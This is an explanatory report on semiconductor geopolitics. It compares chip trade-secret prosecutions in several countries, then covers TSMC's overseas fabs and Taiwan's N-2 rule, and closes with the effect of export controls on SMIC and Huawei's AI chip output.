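Taiwan's law resembles the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which also has two offences. Section 1831 covers theft intended to benefit a foreign government or an organisation or agent working for it. Section 1832 covers theft for anyone else's economic benefit and does not require a foreign connection. Prosecutors may charge both for the same conduct, as they did with Hao Zhang, a Chinese professor who had worked for the American chipmaker Skyworks.

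Zhang and a former classmate who worked at another American chipmaker had taken designs and recipes for phone filters, which separate one radio signal from another. The two men used these to start a business with Tianjin University, a state-run Chinese university. US agents arrested Zhang in 2015 when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. In 2020 a judge convicted him of both offences and sentenced him to 18 months. The other five people indicted did not stand trial.

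| Country and law | Maximum prison term | Example | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Economic Espionage Act | 15 years for a foreign government; 10 years for ordinary theft | Hao Zhang, phone filters | 18 months |
| South Korea, industrial-technology law | 30 years under the general criminal code for leaking national core technology abroad; minimum 3 years | Former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, DRAM secrets for the Chinese company CXMT | 7 years at trial, before appeals |
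| Japan, Unfair Competition Prevention Act | 10 years | Yoshitaka Sugita, Toshiba memory secrets for the South Korean company Hynix | 5 years |
| Netherlands, sanctions law | 6 years | German Aksenov, a former ASML engineer, chip information for Russia | 3 years |

South Korea's law is the toughest of the four on paper. Like Taiwan, South Korea keeps an official list of national core technologies, but its prosecutors don't also have to prove that every file was a trade secret. Since July 2025 they have only had to prove that a suspect knew the technology would be used abroad, rather than that this was the suspect's purpose. The maximum fine for leaking core technology rose at the same time from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won, or more than $4 million.

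A Seoul court sentenced Kim in February 2025 for passing Samsung's 18 nm DRAM technology to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to CXMT about the next generation of memory. They said one Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand, which would not have triggered an alarm for printing or downloading. They also said members of the group had agreed to send four heart symbols as a warning if the authorities stopped one of them.

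Japan's law covers business secrets in general, with no separate offence for chips. Using a secret abroad raises the maximum fine from ¥20 million to ¥30 million, but not the maximum prison term. Sugita had worked for SanDisk, Toshiba's American partner, and copied research on flash memory before joining Hynix in 2008. A Tokyo court convicted him in 2015. Hynix, by then called SK Hynix, had already agreed to pay Toshiba $278 million, and that payment probably worried other employers more than his ¥3 million fine.

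The Dutch case depended on the recipient being in Russia. A Rotterdam court convicted Aksenov in July 2025 of breaking European sanctions by sharing chip information with a contact there. Those sanctions would not have applied to a contact in China. The ordinary Dutch offence of disclosing a company's secrets carries at most six months in prison. A wider espionage law, in effect since May 2025, normally allows up to eight years, but prosecutors must show the suspect acted for a foreign government. A former ASML engineer who took secrets to a private Chinese company might therefore face a much shorter sentence than a TSMC engineer who did the same.

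### Whether prosecution deters theft

Supporters of long sentences can argue that a small fine would hardly deter an engineer, since a Chinese employer may offer several times a Taiwanese salary. Before the 2022 amendments, someone who took TSMC's newest recipe to China might have expected a suspended sentence. The Tokyo Electron judgment made that much less likely.

The risk of being caught matters as much as the sentence. Suppose an engineer believes he has a 5% chance of being caught and would serve six years in prison if convicted. His expected punishment is less than four months. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of being caught would double that. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its length, partly because the later years of a long sentence seem remote.

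This makes TSMC's monitoring important to the law's effect. Engineers know that the company watches for unusual access but not what it looks for, so they cannot easily judge what would go undetected. However, the first Tokyo Electron meeting took place nearly two years before TSMC complained, and a thief might avoid electronic monitoring by using a notebook, as the Samsung researcher allegedly did.

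The threat of prosecution probably deters people most if they intend to stay where they are. An engineer with a family and a house in Hsinchu has a lot to lose, even if the chance of conviction is small. The threat is much weaker for someone who plans to move permanently to China, where Taiwanese and American police cannot make arrests. Former ASML staff have worked on China's attempt to build an EUV machine despite the legal risks.

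Catching every thief would still not protect most know-how, because engineers carry it in their memories. TSMC recovered 21 documents from Chen Chih-chien, but Lo still has the knowledge he gained in 21 years at the company. He may remember which designs for a future transistor failed and why, which could save Intel months of trials even without stolen files. Much of what he remembers is experience he can lawfully use. Some of it may be a trade secret, but proving that Intel used it would be extremely difficult.

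An etching engineer may know in detail only a few dozen of the thousand or more steps in a chipmaking process, so a company that wants the whole process has to hire a team, which attracts attention. Lo is more valuable than most engineers because he oversaw many teams, though he would not remember every setting. His knowledge will also become less useful over time. A two-year non-compete would keep him from joining a rival until July 2027. By then, competitors could have bought 2 nm chips and studied them under a microscope, but TSMC's 14-angstrom process would still be a year from production.

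Non-competes and criminal investigations also hold back engineers who have stolen nothing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors changed jobs less often after Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, especially if they specialised in narrow technical fields. The study concerns civil contracts, but chip engineers are highly specialised, and fear of prison could discourage them from changing jobs more than fear of a lawsuit.

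TSMC itself gained from this kind of move when it hired Lo in 2004, after he had worked for 18 years at Intel, then the world leader in chipmaking. If American prosecutors had treated that experience as a national secret, TSMC might have lost one of the people who helped it overtake Intel. An engineer's right to use general skills at a new job therefore matters to the industry as well as to the engineer.

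Prosecutors can limit the damage by concentrating on copied files, payments and secret meetings, which an honest engineer can easily avoid. A case built on remembered settings would be much more worrying, because engineers cannot choose to forget what they know when they change jobs. The Taiwanese convictions so far have involved photographs. Lo's case could come closer to relying on memory if the seized boxes contain little of importance.

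### What the number of cases shows

The number of cases depends on how many thefts occur and what share of them the authorities discover, so it can't show whether deterrence works. If engineers commit 100 thefts and investigators discover 10%, there are ten cases. If a tougher law then halves the number of thefts to 50 while better monitoring raises the discovery rate to 20%, there are still ten cases.

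South Korean police recorded 12 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The increase is weak evidence that tough penalties had failed, because Chinese recruiters might have been more active, the police might have been working harder or companies might have been reporting more. An increase in Taiwan after 2023 would be even harder to interpret, because the government has expanded its list of core technologies, which turned some ordinary trade-secret thefts into national-security cases.

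The counts also exclude thefts that companies deal with privately. An employer may prefer to get its files back and dismiss the engineer, especially if a trial would embarrass it in front of customers. A case against an engineer who photographs one file counts the same as a case against a group that takes an entire process, so the total could fall even as losses grow.

A conviction establishes that a particular person stole a specific secret, and court records can show how. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how often employees tried to copy files before and after the law changed, including attempts that never reached a prosecutor. TSMC's access records could supply some of this data, but the company has good reason to keep them private because they would also show thieves what activity it fails to detect.

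## Moving chip production out of Taiwan, 2020 to 2026

Taiwan imprisons engineers for passing TSMC's process recipes to foreign companies, but TSMC itself sends recipes to its fabs in Arizona and Japan, which cannot run without them. The American and Japanese governments have spent billions of dollars to get these fabs built.

### Why governments pay

The United States had 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and 12% in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. Its 2020 study with Boston Consulting Group estimated that an advanced fab costs about 30% more to build and run for ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The study attributed 40–70% of the difference to foreign subsidies, a finding that helped companies argue for subsidies of their own. But the gap is real, and a chipmaker that takes on the higher cost gets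 little in return. If a war or an earthquake closes Taiwan's fabs, many of the losses fall on phone makers, carmakers and cloud companies, few of which had been willing to pay extra for a second source.

Congress tried to bring more chip production to the United States with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and a 25% tax credit for fabs and their machines. Companies that take the grants agree not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. In April 2024, TSMC and the Commerce Department announced up to $6.6 billion in grants for the company's fabs in Arizona.

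The tax credit may be worth much more. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025, so a fab with $20 billion of qualifying buildings and machines qualifies for a $7 billion credit. Under the 2022 law, the credit covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026, which may partly explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4.

### Arizona

TSMC planned to spend $12 billion in Phoenix when it announced the site in 2020. The plan has grown to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. (President Trump said $365 billion at the December ceremony, and TSMC corrected the figure.) Much of this money is still only promised. Taiwan's government had approved about a sixth of the total by September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

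TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. The city is not a neutral source, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab now contributes to TSMC's profits, which would be difficult with poor yields.

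TSMC's second Arizona fab is behind schedule. TSMC (2022) planned to start making 3 nm chips there in 2026, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the current target as the second half of 2027. Builders finished the structure in 2025, so equipping it and raising the yield will take about two years. A third fab should make 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm) chips by the end of the decade.

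Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona fab in 2026. If each were the size of a phone processor, about one square centimetre, a wafer would yield about 570 working chips and the order would take around 175,000 wafers. That is a little over 1% of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025. Nvidia and AMD also use the fab, so its total output is larger, but still a small part of TSMC's production.

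Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) noted in May that many of these wafers went to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant this year, and the American packaging company Amkor plans to open one nearby in 2028. Until then, TSMC could still make the silicon for an AI processor in Phoenix during a blockade of Taiwan, but no nearby plant could join it to its memory at scale.

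C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below. Almost all the rest would be in Taiwan, where TSMC is still expanding. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the new fab should start production in the first half of 2028, only months after Arizona's first 3 nm line.

### Chip tariffs and the trade deal

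The Trump administration preferred tariffs to grants. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating chip imports under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump spoke of a 100% tariff with exemptions for companies that build in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of AI chips but exempted American data centres. He postponed the broader tariff.

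The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal the same week. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and offered relief from any future chip tariff. A Taiwanese company building an American fab could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity duty-free, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the fab was finished.

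A company building a fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month can import 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it has to start another fab.

The tariff threat brought more chip investment to the United States even though the tariff itself was not in place. Taiwan was still negotiating its quotas in late May, according to Central News Agency's *Semiconductor Section 232 tariff status pending* (2026), and TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan in July. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal, while Wei, quoted in the same release, credits demand from American customers. Demand probably explains why TSMC needs so many new fabs, and the tariff threat probably explains why it is putting more of them in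 Arizona.

Taiwan also made concessions on export controls. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that, under the trade agreement, the economy ministry plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule. TSMC's exports would then face similar limits under Taiwanese law, based on a rule Taiwan had no part in writing.

### Kumamoto and Rapidus

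Japan made about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s and about a tenth by 2019. To recover, its government paid TSMC to build fabs in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, and is funding Rapidus's plan to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido.

The Kumamoto fabs belong to a joint venture between TSMC, Sony, Denso and Toyota. The first began production in December 2024, making 12 to 28 nm chips, which suit image sensors and cars. Japan offered up to ¥476 billion for it, around 40% of the cost, and up to ¥732 billion for a second fab. TSMC first planned to make 6 nm chips there, but in February 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the second fab would make 3 nm chips instead. Japan would then have production close to the leading edge, but would still depend on TSMC to decide what the fab makes and when to upgrade it.

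Rapidus is meant to avoid that dependence. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion, and the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by the end of 2025. Rapidus licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, which had shown a test chip in 2021, and sent well over a hundred engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York. It started its pilot line in April 2025 and had working prototype transistors by July. In February 2026 it raised about ¥270 billion more from the state and some thirty companies. It aims to begin mass production in 2027.

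Getting a good yield on a large chip takes much more work after the transistor itself functions. IBM can teach Rapidus how to build a 2 nm transistor, but it sold its fabs in 2015 and has no recent experience of making millions of wafers. Rapidus has to learn high-volume production itself, without the revenue from older nodes that funds TSMC's trials. It plans to process wafers one at a time and collect more data from each, which could help it learn faster. Even so, volume production in 2027 would be remarkably fast for a company that has not produced an earlier node.

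### The N-2 rule

Taiwan's government wants to keep TSMC's newest processes in the country. Under what officials call the N-2 rule, a fab abroad must be at least two generations behind the newest generation in Taiwan. Lin Faa-jeng, the deputy science minister, told parliament in December 2025 that TSMC could take its 1.6 nm process abroad only after developing a 1.4 nm or 1.2 nm process in Taiwan (TVBS News, *Legislator questions Taiwan’s technology export safeguards*, 2025).

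That example shows how loose the rule is. A 1.6 nm process could be two generations behind a 1.2 nm process but would be only one behind a 1.4 nm process. The count also depends on A16, which is essentially TSMC's 2 nm process with the power wiring moved to the back of the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, Arizona's 3 nm fab will comply in 2027 only if A16 counts as a separate generation.

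The table shows both counts for TSMC's April 2026 roadmap. A14 (1.4 nm) is scheduled to enter production in 2028. A13, a smaller version of A14, and A12, which moves A14's power wiring to the back of the chip, follow in 2029. Each count treats A12 the same way as A16 because the same question applies to both.

| Process in Arizona | Target date | Newest process in Taiwan | Generations behind if A16 and A12 are separate | Generations behind if A16 belongs with 2 nm and A12 with A14 |
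|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | In production | 2 nm | 2 | 2 |
| 3 nm | Second half of 2027 | A16 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 nm | End of the decade | A12 | 3 | 1 |
| A16 | End of the decade | A12 | 2 | 1 |

Today's 4 nm production is allowed under either way of counting. The later plans all depend on an interpretation that the government has not settled. Even under the more lenient count, A16 production abroad has to wait until A12 is in production in Taiwan.

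Officials have changed the rule several times. In November 2024 Wu Cheng-wen, the science council's chair, said TSMC could discuss making 2 nm chips abroad once it had moved on to the next generation, according to TechNode's *TSMC considers overseas 2nm production after 2025* (2024). Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* quotes J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, as leaving that decision to the company. In March 2025 another minister promised to keep overseas production one generation behind Taiwan's (N-1), according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC’s U.S. investment* (2025). The premier repeated that promise when parliament changed the investment law in April. By December, Lin was describing a gap of two generations.

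Article 22 of Taiwan's *Industrial Innovation Statute* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025) requires companies to get approval before making certain foreign investments. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions if an investment affects national security or harms economic development, and in serious cases it can order a company to withdraw from a foreign project. *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025) describes the change as a move from monitoring capital to judging risk, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

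Parliament left the cabinet to decide when the new Article 22 takes effect. In November 2025 a lawyer, Chen Yen-po, complained that the ministry had not updated its regulations to match, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025). The old rules already required TSMC to get approval for any foreign investment above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), so the ministry could already block an Arizona fab. It could, for example, have refused the $20 billion payment to TSMC's American subsidiary that it approved in July.

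This power applies to money, but the rule is meant to protect know-how. Once TSMC has funded a fab and filled it with modern machines, upgrading the fab to a newer process may take less new capital, and Taiwan's trade controls may not cover a process recipe sent without goods. TSMC is unlikely to defy its own government, so an informal understanding may be enough. But the government would be relying on the company's goodwill while American customers and officials press for newer chips.

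Expectations for TSMC's Arizona site have already changed. TrendForce had summarised a Taiwanese newspaper report that the site would stop at 1.6 nm and that 1.4 nm production would stay centred in Taiwan. At the December groundbreaking, TSMC listed A14, its 1.4 nm process, among those it eventually expects to run in Phoenix, but gave no date. AMD said it planned to use A14 there.

### The lawful export of secrets

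To start a chipmaking process in Phoenix, TSMC has to send the recipes, run test wafers, compare the results with those from Taiwan and correct the differences between supposedly identical machines. Documents alone are not enough for this work. In 2023 TSMC said it could not find enough skilled workers in Arizona to install its equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

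Moving production out of Taiwan involves core-technology secrets, which the National Security Act protects only against people who act without the owner's permission. An engineer can legally take a 4 nm recipe to Phoenix on TSMC's instructions, but commits a national-security crime by emailing it without permission to Intel's fab in nearby Chandler. The recipe is equally useful to an American fab in both cases. The difference is that TSMC chose to send it to Phoenix and profits from its use there.

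The owner's permission is a sensible test for theft but a poor one for national security, because TSMC's shareholders gain from selling more chips wherever the company makes them. Taiwan could lose some of its control over the technology through a lawful investment abroad, so the government needs something like the N-2 rule as well as the criminal law.

When a process recipe reaches Arizona, it also becomes subject to American export rules (the EAR), which cover technology located in the United States, whoever developed it. American officials therefore gain some control over where it goes next. More people also learn the recipe, and some of them will later work for Intel. If a local employee photographs a process file in Phoenix, American prosecutors would normally handle the case, and they might give Taiwan's interests less weight than Taiwanese prosecutors would.

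Companies can also disagree about who is entitled to share know-how. GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's fabs in 2015, sued IBM in 2023, alleging that IBM had given Rapidus and Intel trade secrets that now belonged to GlobalFoundries. IBM rejected the claim, and the companies settled in January 2025. By then, the Japanese government was spending heavily on Rapidus's fab, for which IBM was the main technology partner.

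### Earthquakes and gas

Earthquakes have disrupted Taiwan's fabs several times, but so far the fabs have recovered quickly. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. It put its losses at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million. A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to TSMC's Tainan fabs, cost the company NT$5.3 billion.

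Kumamoto is no safer from earthquakes than Taiwan. Earthquakes there in April 2016 stopped Sony's image-sensor fab, which did not return to full production until the end of July, and another struck the prefecture in July 2026. A single earthquake is very unlikely to stop both a fab in Japan and Taiwan's fabs, but customers benefit from this only if both can make the same chip. Kumamoto's current lines cannot replace 3 nm production, and even a fab with the right process could take over only if it had spare capacity and had already tested the design.

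Fuel is a more serious weakness because a shortage would affect all of Taiwan's fabs at once. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Gas provides nearly half of its electricity, and about a third of that gas has come from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. Companies have had to store only about 11 days' supply of gas. The war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, endangered the Qatari shipments.

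TSMC seems to have avoided a major stoppage. Its share of foundry revenue reached a record in the second quarter and rose again in the third, which would be hard to explain if its fabs had lost power for long. The cost to Taiwan may still have been considerable. A headline carried with Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026) put the expected rise in the state power company's 2026 fuel costs at more than NT$120 billion, or nearly $4 billion. The war probably accounts for much of the increase. In June the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan put energy security first among the chip industry's priorities in its *2026 semiconductor position paper* (2026).

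In 2026 Taiwan could look for gas from Australia and the United States, and ships could still reach its ports. A blockade would be much harder to withstand. If China stopped the ships, the power company would have to ration electricity within weeks. China could therefore halt chip production, which uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, without damaging the fabs.

### What a stoppage would cost

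Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of billions of dollars to $10 trillion, mainly because they cover different events. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year and nothing else went wrong, electronics makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue. They estimated that replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion.

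In December 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips. The estimate left out sanctions and any military response. Bloomberg Economics included both in January 2024 and estimated that a war involving the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost 5% of world output.

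Only the first estimate isolates the foundries, so it is the best guide to the losses that new fabs elsewhere might prevent. In Bloomberg's war scenario, much of the loss comes from broken trade with China and falling markets, which new fabs in Arizona would not prevent. The figures also mix revenue, which counts a chip again when a phone maker sells the phone containing it, with output, which counts only the value each company adds.

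All three estimates predate most of the recent spending on AI, so they probably understate the loss to that industry. AI companies could keep using the chips they already own, but they would receive very few new ones until Samsung, Intel or TSMC's foreign fabs could expand.

### The silicon shield

Some Taiwanese see this potential damage as protection. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000. He argued that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needed, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend it. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. On this view, each advanced fab TSMC builds in Arizona gives the United States slightly less reason to risk a war.

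Critics think the fabs could make an attack more likely. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, responded to such ideas by saying that an invader could not run the fabs, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu was almost certainly right, since an occupied fab would lose its spare parts and foreign engineers. But if the Chinese government expected to lose access to advanced chips anyway, it might be satisfied with denying them to the United States.

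American export controls have made that problem worse. The shield deters China only while China has something to lose, and since 2020 the United States has stopped TSMC from selling Chinese companies many of its most valuable chips. China still buys large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, so a stoppage would hurt it, but it would lose much less of the computing power it needs for AI than the United States would.

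No one can tell how much the shield has deterred China. Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC led the world in chipmaking, and it avoided war during that time too. Fear of American forces and of failure could explain its restraint equally well.

The evidence that dependence attracts pressure from friendly countries is much clearer. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and argued that Taiwan's dominance made the island harder to defend. In January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called impossible. Taiwan still accepted a deal that rewards its companies for building in the United States, and it could not easily refuse the country that sells it most of its weapons.

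The new fabs will probably weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" more slowly than either side suggests. TSMC develops its processes in Hsinchu, and most of its researchers work in Taiwan. If they stopped work, the Phoenix fabs could keep using their existing processes but would have no newer ones to install.

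## What the controls had done to Chinese chipmaking by 2026

Chinese fabs kept the machines they already owned, but since 2022 they have been unable to buy the best new foreign ones or rely on American engineers for servicing. By 2026 SMIC was still making 7 nm chips and had improved the process twice.

Sales figures show how much equipment China bought, and teardowns of finished chips show what its best fab can make. Output is harder to judge because SMIC does not publish its yields or its production by node. Researchers have to estimate both, and their estimates of China's AI chip production differ widely.

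### What China bought

China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply after the first US rule.

| Year | New rules in force | China's equipment purchases | ASML's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None on advanced fabs in general | $29.6 billion | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | United States (October) | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | Japan (July), Netherlands (September), United States (from October) | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion |
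| 2024 | Netherlands and Japan (September), United States (December) | $49.5 billion | €10.2 billion |

The 2024 total was a record, according to the equipment industry's trade association, SEMI, whose figures include foreign-owned fabs in China. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, argues that Chinese companies were mostly buying early because they expected stricter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said their Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably still in storage. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders from earlier years, which explains part of its jump in 2023.

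Most of this equipment was for older chips, which the rules allowed, so the record doesn't show that the controls failed. But it does mean that Chinese fabs had a large stock of machines and spare parts when the rules tightened. In early 2025, SEMI predicted that China's spending on fab equipment would fall by 24% that year, to $38 billion. It then reported a notable rise in shipments to China in the third quarter. It later forecast that sales would decline gradually from 2026, so the slump seems to have come later than expected.

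American customs records miss much of what US toolmakers sell to China. In 2021 the three largest US toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of American equipment exports to China. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, CSIS found, because the companies were shipping more from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

The toolmakers' own accounts are a better guide. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27% in its 2023 financial year to 37% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. Lam Research's rose from 26% to 42% and then fell to 34% over the same period. Tokyo Electron's was almost half in spring 2024 and later fell to about 40%.

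ASML expects China to provide 20% of its revenue in 2026, or about €9 billion, according to Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. China's share was 36% in 2024, but revenue from China has fallen by only about a tenth. ASML's sales to the rest of the world have roughly doubled, from €18 billion to €36 billion, because of the AI boom. The cost of the controls to ASML would be much more obvious in a weak market.

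### What the teardowns found

The Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025, is the most revealing Chinese chip that engineers have cut open and measured so far. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as N+3, SMIC's third version of 7 nm, rather than the 5 nm process some observers had guessed. It found N+3 much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

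Six months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's 6 nm process, in production since 2020, has 108 million. The TSMC process planned for Nvidia's next AI chips has about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

SMIC spaces the wires in its lowest layer 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. The answer to the question in Ahmad and Wagner's title is therefore yes, but it is misleading because Intel moved its power wiring to the back of the chip and doesn't have to pack the front so tightly.

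Huawei's history gives a better idea of what the controls did. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were the first two customers for TSMC's 5 nm process. Five years later, Huawei's best phone chip was made on a less dense process than the one it had lost access to. The chip also uses much more power than its competitors. On one standard test, Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, although some of that difference comes from Apple's better design.

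Teardowns can also expose foreign parts. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as the TSMC dies that Sophgo had ordered. Counting it as a Chinese-made chip would have meant overestimating what SMIC could produce. But a teardown of a working chip can't show how many defective ones the fab discarded.

### Why repeated exposures are expensive

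SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it has to make patterns finer than its immersion DUV machines can print. For the transistors' fins, it appears to start with lines 128 nm apart. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film and etches away the original line, which leaves two lines in its place. Repeating the process turns the two into four, 32 nm apart. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines into the right shapes.

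According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC now appears to expose some layers up to four times. A scanner that exposes 240 wafers an hour can finish only 60 an hour if a layer needs four exposures, so the fab needs four times as many scanners for that layer. The extra coating and etching also take up time on other machines.

The extra passes also lower the yield. If there are thirty of them and each spoils half a percent of the chips, the fab loses 14% of its output. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" for this reason.

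SMIC keeps its yields secret, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips had doubled in a year, from about 20% to nearly 40%. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and roughly 80 such dies fit on a wafer. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% therefore increases the number of good dies per wafer from about 16 to about 32, enough for 16 processors instead of eight.

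Huawei gained even more by making the dies smaller. Its 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 143 of those dies fit on a wafer. At the defect rate that gives the larger die a 40% yield, about 58% of the smaller dies work, so a wafer provides 82 good dies, enough for 41 processors. Each processor has 40% less silicon, but the wafer provides about one and a half times as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

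### How many AI chips China makes

SMIC's business is clearly good, but this question can't be answered from its accounts. The company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with its fabs running at 93.7% of capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the next quarter. But SMIC credited that growth to power-management, memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*), which don't usually need a 7 nm process.

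IAPS estimates that in 2026 China will produce 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies, but does not explain how it reached that figure. It can't be a simple count of chips, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, expects Huawei alone to make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

Epoch AI also weights the chips by speed, using Nvidia's H100 from 2022 as the unit. By that measure, Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's equal 23 million.

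| Estimate for 2026 | What it compares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | AI chips made in China and by US companies | 1–2% |
| Epoch AI, number of chips | Huawei and Nvidia | About 25% |
| Epoch AI, computing power | Huawei and Nvidia | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, computing power with only Chinese stacked memory | Huawei and Nvidia | About 0.5% |

The IAPS figure makes sense as a share of computing power if it leaves out chips that need foreign memory. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 990,000 of Huawei's 2026 processors could use Chinese memory, and each is about half as fast as an H100. Together they would equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Adding Google's and AMD's chips to the American side would lower the share, and adding other Chinese designers would raise it. Huawei made about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies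 delivered in 2025.

Memory affects these estimates so much because AI processors need stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before the United States restricted HBM sales to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, which is only beginning to make HBM in volume. Half of Huawei's 2026 processors use slower memory instead. This memory suits the first stage of answering a user's question better than the second, when the chip has to read the model's data repeatedly.

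Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is the weakest part of its calculation because it starts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which could have other causes. But a large error would not change the overall result much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

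Other Chinese companies may instead be short of manufacturing capacity, which *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes as the immediate constraint. This is probably true for the smaller designers, which have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Huawei has more room to adjust because it could make fewer phone chips and more AI chips. At the yields in the example above, a million Ascend 950s would take about 24,000 wafers, while forty million phone processors would take more than 100,000. Huawei would still need memory for the extra AI chips.

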